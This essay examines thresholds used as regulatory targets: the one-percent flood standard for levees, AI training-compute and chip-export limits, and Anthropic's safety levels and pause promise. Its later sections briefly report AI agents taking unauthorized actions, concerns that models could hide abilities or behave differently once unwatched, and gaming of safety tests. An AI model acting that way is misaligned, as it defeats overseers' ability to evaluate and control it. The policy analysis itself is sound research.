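Suppose a town can afford a levee for the 80-year flood, the 100-year flood or the 500-year flood. The 80-year levee would give real protection, but under the method FEMA used until it began work on a replacement in 2011, the agency would map the land behind it as if the levee did not exist. The 100-year levee would free owners from compulsory insurance and the town from the federal building rules. The 500-year levee would cost more and bring the same exemptions. A town council that mainly wants the exemptions will choose the 100-year levee.

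The National Research Council concluded that the system encourages communities to build levees "that protect only to the one percent" flood, which had become the de facto design standard for most levees seeking accreditation. FEMA had raised the same worry in 1980. The incentive is clear, but it is harder to know how many levees would have been taller without the rule, because height is expensive and some towns would have built only to the 100-year level or lower anyway. The rule may even have raised a few levees that would otherwise have fallen short of that level.

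Building to the minimum also leaves a levee with little room for deterioration. Banks erode, animals burrow into them and the ground sinks. New roofs and pavement upstream send more rain into the river, so the one-percent flood can grow. If the yearly chance of a given flood rises from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of seeing it within 30 years rises from 26 to 45 percent. A levee that only just qualified may then lose its accreditation, which places homeowners who bought outside the flood zone inside it.

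### Building behind the levee

Once FEMA accredits a levee, most communities treat the land behind it as outside the floodplain, and no federal rule requires builders there to elevate new houses. Many residents assume the levee protects them from all floods. As more people move in, a levee failure would do more harm, even if the levee stays just as strong.

A house behind a levee and a raised house outside it can both meet the one-percent standard but face very different risks. Suppose a river rises four feet above the one-percent level, enough to overtop a levee with three feet of freeboard. A house outside the levee, with its floor raised to the one-percent level, takes in four feet of water. A house behind the levee, with its floor ten feet below the one-percent level, could take in as much as 14 feet. The house behind the levee floods less often but much more deeply, and its owner is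 less likely to have insurance.

A calculation, again with invented figures, shows how development can reverse the gain from a levee. Suppose 500 unprotected homes have a 5 percent chance each year of a flood that does $50,000 of damage to each home. A new levee lowers the chance to 1 percent, but a flood that gets past it is deeper and does $150,000 of damage per home. The town then grows to 3,000 homes.

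| | Yearly chance of flood | Loss in one flood | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 homes, no levee | 5% | $25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 homes, levee | 1% | $75 million | $0.75 million |
| 3,000 homes, levee | 1% | $450 million | $4.5 million |

The levee lowers the average loss only until the town passes about 830 homes. The best height therefore depends on how much will stand behind the levee, which the one-percent standard does not take into account. Building the levee may still have been a good idea, since 3,000 households get somewhere to live and some might otherwise have settled in equally risky places.

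In February 1986, a certified levee at Linda-Olivehurst, on California's lower Yuba River, broke after the flood had peaked 8.6 feet below the levee's top. The National Research Council reports that the breach was 170 feet wide, flooded entire neighborhoods, killed several people and caused an economic loss of $1.5 billion. The case is good evidence against treating certified levees as safe, but weaker evidence against the one-percent height, because a taller levee with the same structural weakness might have broken too. The levee was also certified before FEMA published its detailed accreditation rule, which came six months after the breach.

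The National Research Council cites an estimate that the levee system on the lower Mississippi prevented more than $110 billion of damage during the record floods of 2011. The argument against one-percent levees in cities is about how high to build them and what to allow behind them. The Corps estimated in 2013 that 14 million structures stood behind the levees it oversaw, while FEMA counted 8.6 million housing units in its mapped flood zones (National Research Council).

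### The case for a single standard

About 75 floodplain experts met in Washington in 2004 to ask whether the one-percent standard was good enough. According to the ASFPM Foundation, they credited it with uniformity, administrative ease and "a baseline for equity". A mortgage lender can check which side of a line a house is on, and a town cannot easily negotiate a weaker standard than its neighbor's. By 2004, some 20,000 communities were managing their flood hazards, and surveys after disasters had found that buildings in the mapped zone suffered less damage if they were built after the regulations began. A presidential task force had concluded in 1983 that no better alternative was available and that switching to another standard did not justify the expense.

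The geographer Gilbert White did much to promote alternatives to levees. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Gilbert F. White*, he favored rules that towns developed as part of a plan for using the floodplain over rules that merely met "a relatively simple requirement" from the federal government. His approach would fit local conditions better, but it would be much harder for a small town with no engineers on its staff, which could at least enforce a national minimum.

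Critics also point to floods outside the line. EARTH Magazine's *Out of bounds* reports that about a quarter of insured flood damage nationwide occurred there, and E&E News' *The myth of the 100-year flood* cites a study that found 55 percent of Houston's flood insurance claims from 1999 to 2009 came from outside it. These figures are a serious warning against assuming that homes outside the line are safe, but they don't show that the line is useless. More than 90 percent of US homes are outside it, so a quarter of the insured damage is far less per home there than inside. Counting uninsured losses would probably narrow that gap, because fewer people outside the line have to buy flood insurance.

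The 2004 experts defended one percent as a general standard for floodplains but called it inadequate for levees, because failures could be disastrous. A 2006 evaluation led by Gerald Galloway, an engineer who later chaired the National Research Council's committee, agreed and recommended keeping the one-percent flood for land-use rules but recognizing urban levees only if they protected against the 500-year flood. A single national standard is convenient for insurance and building rules, but that is a poor reason to use it for levee heights, since engineers have to work out the height of each levee separately anyway.

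### Separating insurance from levee height

California departed most clearly from the federal one-percent insurance standard, which did not change. Its legislature required levees protecting urban areas to withstand the 200-year flood, which has about a 14 percent chance of occurring in 30 years. A White House committee that studied the Mississippi and Missouri floods of 1993 recommended the standard project flood for levees around population centers, but neither Congress nor the administration acted on it.

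Other proposals would have changed the insurance and let towns choose how high to build their levees. In 1982 an earlier National Research Council panel recommended lower premiums behind existing levees that could hold at least a 25-year flood, and compulsory insurance on low ground behind any levee that could not hold a 500-year flood (National Research Council). A town would then have gained from a modest levee and gained more from a very high one. After that report, FEMA adopted engineering criteria but not these insurance proposals.

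Pressure for partial credit returned when FEMA updated its maps in the 2000s and found that many accredited levees might not meet its own rule. Communities suddenly faced compulsory insurance again, and in 2011, 27 senators asked the agency to stop modeling substandard levees as if they were absent. FEMA agreed to develop a method for giving these levees some credit. Congress went further in the Biggert-Waters Act of 2012, which directed FEMA to adjust premiums to each property's current flood risk and to map the areas at risk behind levees.

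The 2013 committee wanted FEMA to calculate risk across the whole floodplain, including the chance that a levee would break and the depth of water at each property. Premiums could then fall gradually as protection improved, instead of dropping to zero at a single levee height. The committee acknowledged that this would make the one-percent line less important but would not eliminate it.

The committee also opposed compulsory insurance behind accredited levees, which the 2006 evaluation had favored. Studies put compliance with the existing requirement between 50 and 78 percent, probably nearer the bottom of that range, so extending it seemed unlikely to work. The earlier reformers had a fair point, though, because a yearly insurance bill reminds people that the levee can fail. Accurate prices would help settle the disagreement only if people bought the policies, and the committee admitted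 that people who know about a risk do not always act on it.

Despite all of this, the accreditation rule, section 65.10, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas* in July 2026. The flood standard shows that a threshold can work tolerably well for the decision it was set to inform and still be a bad target, especially when people get the full benefit by just reaching it.

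## Compute and chip-performance thresholds in law

Some AI laws impose duties based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the European Union, developers must assess a model for large-scale risks if training it takes slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but usually not if it takes slightly less. US export law sets a comparable limit on chip performance, and chip makers have openly designed products to stay under it. The evidence that AI developers plan training runs to stay under compute thresholds is much weaker.

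### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating by compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to predict text better and to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. More capable models can also do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because they have to reserve the hardware. That gives them time to secure the weights, whereas they can't run capability tests until they have a model.

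The amount of compute used in a training run also indicates how much the run costs. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so most universities and small companies fall below a threshold set at either level.

A training run of this size is hard to hide. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip released in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks. Training runs use only part of a chip's peak speed, and at 40 percent, 10,000 A100s would need about 13 weeks. A cloud company renting out that many chips would know, and could confirm the total to a regulator without seeing the developer's code or data.

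The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is only indirectly related to harm. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk, and each of these correlations is loose. Heim and Koessler accept that this makes compute a very crude proxy. OpenAI has since proposed basing shared limits instead on perplexity, a direct measure of how well a model predicts text.

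### What each line triggers

| Compute line | Source | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines, 2025 | Indicates a general-purpose model, whose developer owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk: notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
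| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, protection of weights and safety tests; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, 2025 | Makes the developer a "frontier developer" with duties of transparency |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 | Similar duties, from January 2027 |

The EU's higher compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model with such capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, still gives this figure. The Commission can change it as technology develops.

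The law allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model is above the threshold may try to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

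Officials have to find a model below the threshold themselves before they can designate it. If a developer reports that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission learns about it with very little effort. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

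California also adopted a compute threshold, but only on its second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but imposed lighter duties.

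### Estimating a training run

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

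A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the EU line at:

D = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 50 billion parameters would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 33.3 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion parameters, is well over the threshold. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the Austrian regulator RTR, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

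Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Developers have to make the estimate before the main training run begins, notify the Commission within two weeks if it is above the threshold, and keep tracking the total if it is below.

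### Less training for the same ability

Heim and Koessler describe compute as hard to circumvent because a developer that trains the same kind of model with less compute will get a weaker model. This holds only while the method stays the same. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that reduce the training needed to reach a given level of ability.

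In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, and they put the largest savings at around tenfold. With a 60 percent saving, a model that would ordinarily take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold.

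The developer must add the compute the teacher model uses to write the training text, unless that text is public. A teacher with 400 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 2 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from 8 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁴. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate text that the developer discards. If the teacher had to write 4 trillion tokens to yield 2 trillion good ones, the total would be 1.12 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold.

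The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher does not count. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a company could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the distilled model. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, seem to block much of this by treating whatever a developer later makes from its own large training run, by distillation or otherwise, as the same model for legal purposes. This fits awkwardly with the rule that excludes the teacher's training, and it leaves a company that distills another company's model in a better position than one that distills its own. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly, by covering models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train.

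Developers can also move more work to later-stage training, when they refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether this compute counted. The EU and California both count it, but moving work to this stage can still reduce the total if an operation performed late in training improves the model more than one performed early.

Heim and Koessler recommended ignoring later-stage compute because it usually came to about 1 percent of the original run and many companies fine-tune the same model. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count it only above 15 percent. Both proposals came before developers put very large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Ignoring later-stage compute would now leave out much more.

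Thresholds based on training compute do not count the compute a model uses to answer requests. A model can perform better by writing many candidate answers and choosing the best, or by reasoning at length before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos roughly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding. Each answer also becomes far more expensive, which makes this a poor way for a company with millions of users to avoid regulation, but the extra cost may matter very little for a few valuable or dangerous tasks.

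A strong model can fall well below the EU line. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported that it was comparable to the leading closed models of the time. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to the parameters in use, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU line. The United States was restricting the chips DeepSeek could buy, which gave the company an obvious reason, unrelated to European law, to use less compute.

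### Chips designed to an export limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a license for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that met both of two conditions. A chip's processing performance, calculated as its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was aimed at chips suited to large clusters, where thousands of processors constantly exchange results while training one model.

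Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both conditions for restriction. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did the same arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The company said publicly that the chip passed the government's test. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the data rate cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it was legal to sell because it met only one of the two conditions.

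The slower connection between chips was a handicap, but engineers could work around much of it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and designed its software to reduce the traffic between them.

The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate condition. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license. To stop companies from selling several small chips in place of one large one, the department added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It also created a lower band of controls, starting at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

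Nvidia then built the H20. Its score was 2,368, about 1 percent below the new band, and its density was about 2.9. It had roughly 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, which made it much worse for training. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model.

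Nvidia broke no law by designing a chip beneath the limits, which is what any company must do to comply with them. The limits still had some effect, because the chip China got was far weaker for training. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, thought such designs defeated the limits' purpose. In December 2023 she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

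In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. In July it said it would grant licenses, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption against such sales with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The rule restricts memory bandwidth, which had been a strength of the H20, but its performance limit is more than four times the one from 2022. The limit rose because the government changed its mind about which chips companies could sell to China, a change that chip makers could not have brought about through design alone.

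### Whether developers size training runs to the law

No comparable evidence has emerged about AI models. Pistillo and Villalobos show how a developer could stay under a compute threshold without making its model less capable. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that the EU threshold gives companies a reason to stay under it without making their models less dangerous. These are arguments about incentives, and neither work identifies a developer that chose the size of a training run to stay under a threshold.

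AI developers also have less incentive to stay under the EU threshold than Nvidia had to stay under the export limit. Nvidia needed a license to sell a chip over the limit to a Chinese customer, and billions of dollars in sales were at stake. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can still sell it but has to pay for evaluations, security and reporting, much of which the largest companies do anyway. Frontier companies compete on capability, and staying below the threshold would mean giving up much of the compute they can afford.

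A smaller company planning a run just above the threshold has more to gain from staying under it. A company that intends to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 18.3 trillion tokens, using 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could stop just short of 16.7 trillion tokens and avoid the presumption. Under the scaling relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the model's prediction error would be about 1.4 percent higher, which is below the roughly 2 percent they treat as the smallest statistically detectable difference. The company would lose almost no performance, and the model would be no safer in any way that matters.

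This kind of trimming would be very hard for outsiders to detect. One sign would be an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ and a shortage just above it. But many developers don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to tell 9 × 10²⁴ from 1.1 × 10²⁵. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think trimming isn't happening. Internal planning documents, or the estimates developers make for the Commission, would be much better evidence.

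Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In Epoch's account, OpenAI got more improvement for its money from later-stage training on a smaller model than from another enormous first stage. This is a poor example of evasion because OpenAI had little to gain legally. The federal reporting threshold was gone by then, California had not yet enacted SB 53, and GPT-5 was very probably still above the EU threshold. The case does show that compute is becoming a weaker proxy for capability, since a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have put the more capable one second.

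### A crude filter

The best defense of compute thresholds is that they need only serve as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. In their view, crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and require the developer to evaluate it, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They would let a compute threshold trigger a few precautions, such as security for the weights, if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary. EU law uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though no one thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that number.

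When a threshold is used to trigger review, some false alarms are acceptable. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because by default no one examines models below the threshold. Random misses may be rare enough to accept. But if developers learn to design models to stay below the threshold, the misses are no longer random, and the models that escape evaluation may be those whose makers had the most to gain from avoiding it.

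One remedy, proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), is to make training compute "a floor, not a ceiling", so that a model goes into the strictest class that any of several measures indicates. A model trained with little compute would then still go into a strict class if it did well on tests of dangerous abilities. The drawback is that someone has to run those tests on many more models, which is the work a compute filter is supposed to save. The Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP is a limited version of the same idea.

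Experts disagree about whether compute should serve even as a filter. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute, a statement that averaged 0.28. Support for capability thresholds averaged 1.13.

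Opinion on filtering split partly between industry and everyone else. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny, while the others averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which is one reason to discount their answer, but they also know best how much a developer can change a model's ability without changing the total compute. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The survey's lead author, Jonas Schuett, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as Heim and Koessler did when they defended the filter.

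Survey respondents agreed much more that compute should not be the only basis for judging a system's risk unacceptable, a statement that averaged 1.20. In a public consultation held alongside the survey, 26 of the 45 participants wanted compute combined with other kinds of threshold, and three thought compute alone was enough.

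## Anthropic's safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company used capability thresholds to decide how much protection to build, and it promised to pause training if that protection was not ready in time. The promise made a sizing criterion into an operating rule from the start, whereas McNamara's percentages and the one-percent flood took years to acquire a second use. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. When it slowed some of its work later that year, it gave reasons other than a capability threshold.

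### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

US laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow four biosafety levels. A laboratory can work on the Ebola virus only if it meets the highest level, which requires sealed rooms and full-body suits. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on this system, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. An ASL-2 model may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they are unreliable or no more detailed than what an internet search would find. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon.

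By 2025 the policy separated the thresholds from the levels of protection. A model reached the CBRN-3 threshold, and needed ASL-3 protection, if it could significantly help people with a basic science education create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This level required Anthropic to make its refusals and monitoring hold up against users who kept trying to misuse the model, and to protect the weights well against thieves who did not work for a government. Anthropic expected to assign 5 to 10 percent of its employees to security and related work. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could strengthen a state's weapons program. Those needed ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not defined as of September 2025.

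Unlike a biology laboratory, which knows that a vial contains Ebola before accepting delivery, Anthropic can test a model only after training at least part of it, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. This matters for the pause because Anthropic has to predict when a model will reach the threshold to avoid holding a dangerous model without adequate protection.

### A rule for stopping

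In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its progress outran its ability to provide the required safeguards. Because of that promise, a late security upgrade could stop the company's main work rather than only being a missed deadline.

The policy used the same threshold to plan protections and to decide when to stop work. But a threshold cautious enough for planning could hold back a harmless model while rivals took Anthropic's customers.

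Anthropic tried to solve this with a safety margin. The first version of the policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Testers were supposed to set the warning line so that a model reaching it would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a model falls just under the warning line. The next test comes about seven months later, at four times the effective compute. The danger level is then not far off:

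time left after the test = 12 × log₁₀(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.1 months

The margin ensures that a test comes before the danger, provided the testers put the line in the right place. But safeguards may take a year to build, and the margin leaves only two months to finish them, or one month if effective compute grew a hundredfold a year. So Anthropic could not wait for the warning before starting work on security. It had to forecast when its models would reach the threshold and build for that date, as an engineer does with a sizing criterion.

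### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. The company was about to release the model, its competitors were preparing their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. The capability threshold triggered a review, and Amodei held the release back for further tests, a decision he called painful, according to Infobae. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

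Three months later, on May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time. Its tests had not settled whether the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The difference was hard to dismiss, but it did not prove that the participants could have carried out their plans.

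The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show the model was far enough below. So Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block dangerous help with weapons. It also limited how quickly data could leave its servers, which would give its security staff more time to catch anyone copying the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

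Anthropic did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready. This is the best evidence that the promise worked, since a company that expects to stop work over missing safeguards has a strong reason to finish them. The evidence is limited because Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, and because eight days before the release it revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Any company that must stop work unless it meets a standard has a reason to look for ways to relax it, though this revision may have been sensible, because a trusted employee is much harder to stop than an outside criminal.

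### Whether ASL-3 became a default

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. ASL-3 had become the default for its leading models, and tests for CBRN-3 had little effect on which safeguards it applied to models more capable than Opus 4. Anthropic had already built the safeguards and could reuse them with relatively little effort, and it was unlikely to have better grounds for ruling out that a stronger model had reached the threshold.

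The threshold still separated the leading models from the smaller ones. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, under ASL-2. If the company had been applying ASL-3 by habit, it would probably have applied it to Haiku too. The distinction was useful because classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists, and there is no reason to block those questions on a model that cannot give dangerous help.

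The next important threshold for the most capable models was CBRN-4. Anthropic had described the capability that would require stronger safeguards but not the safeguards themselves, so the if-then commitment was incomplete and its engineers had no standard to build to.

The precautionary rule was also hard to combine with the promise to pause. It is reasonable to add classifiers whenever a test is inconclusive, because adding them unnecessarily does fairly little harm. But a company that stopped training whenever a test was inconclusive would stop often, and more often as its models began to do well on all the easier tests. Anthropic was able to be cautious about Opus 4 partly because it could do so without stopping training.

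### The early warning about gaming

When companies began adopting such policies in 2023, some AI safety researchers predicted that developers would choose measures of dangerous behavior, train their models to do well on them, and declare the models safe. The models would seem safer as they became more capable. These critics wanted a threshold that would stop almost all development and that nobody could game, and they did not think the policies provided one.

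Defenders replied that developers could set thresholds well below the dangerous level and repeat the tests as models improved. They accepted that this would produce false alarms and that a properly cautious threshold would look excessive to most people. They also distinguished tests of ability from tests of good intentions. A developer can easily train a model to give reassuring answers about its goals, but defenders thought it would be much harder for a model trained mainly to predict text to deliberately hide its abilities.

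The critics answered that the tests can fail even if nobody deceives the testers. A model might behave well in every situation in training and testing, then behave differently once it controlled resources it had never had before. Millions of users may also find abilities that a small team of testers missed.

A margin allows for errors in the score, but neither a different pass mark nor repeated testing helps if the test omits a dangerous ability. Anthropic reduced one form of gaming by also testing versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, so that a model could not score as harmless by declining to answer.

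The critics' prediction did not come true with Opus 4. When the tests became less able to show that the model was safe, Anthropic added protection. This is some evidence for the defenders' view, though in this case Anthropic could be cautious without giving up much.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the unconditional pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but stopped promising to have all the safeguards for each higher level in place before continuing. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets targets for its safety and security work. It can miss a target without having to stop training.

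The new version also removed the unconditional promise to pause. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing when its safeguards are inadequate.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't clearly establish whether a model was above or below a threshold. The security planned for the highest levels might be impossible for one company without government help, and governments had not introduced the rules Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

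The arguments about uncertain tests and about competitors support different remedies. If the tests are uncertain, Anthropic could improve them, widen the safety margin, or require a review before any pause. If the problem is that rivals will continue, then even a perfect threshold should not trigger a pause by one company alone. The argument about competitors is the stronger case for dropping the promise, but it was nearly as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise knowing that it had rivals. By 2026 the capability was much closer, and keeping the promise could have hurt Anthropic far more. A company gives up little by signing an if-then commitment when the condition is still distant, so signing one proves little about what the company will do later.

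Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies, told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. A threshold with a required response creates such a moment, even if its position is somewhat arbitrary. A series of Risk Reports can contain better information and still leave readers unsure which report should have led to a halt.

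Anthropic still uses thresholds to classify risks. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on testing the two models, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both findings can be right, because a model may save a skilled team a lot of work without helping it create a new kind of weapon. Experts have to judge where the boundary between the two lies, which is tolerable when deciding how much protection to add. But if crossing CB-2 automatically stopped training, people with a lot to gain would argue over what "novel" means.

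### The slowdowns of 2026

Anthropic paused some work in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses followed actions by its AI agents and did not require a model to reach a new capability threshold.

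*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for a general slowdown and argued that safety work needed time to keep up with capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

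Anthropic had by then delayed its next model's pre-training, the long initial stage of training. The delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

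Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will eventually cost, but it does not support the fear that investors would immediately punish a company for slowing down.

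As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei presented it as a small first step, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The same essay recommended 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

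### What Amodei wants in law

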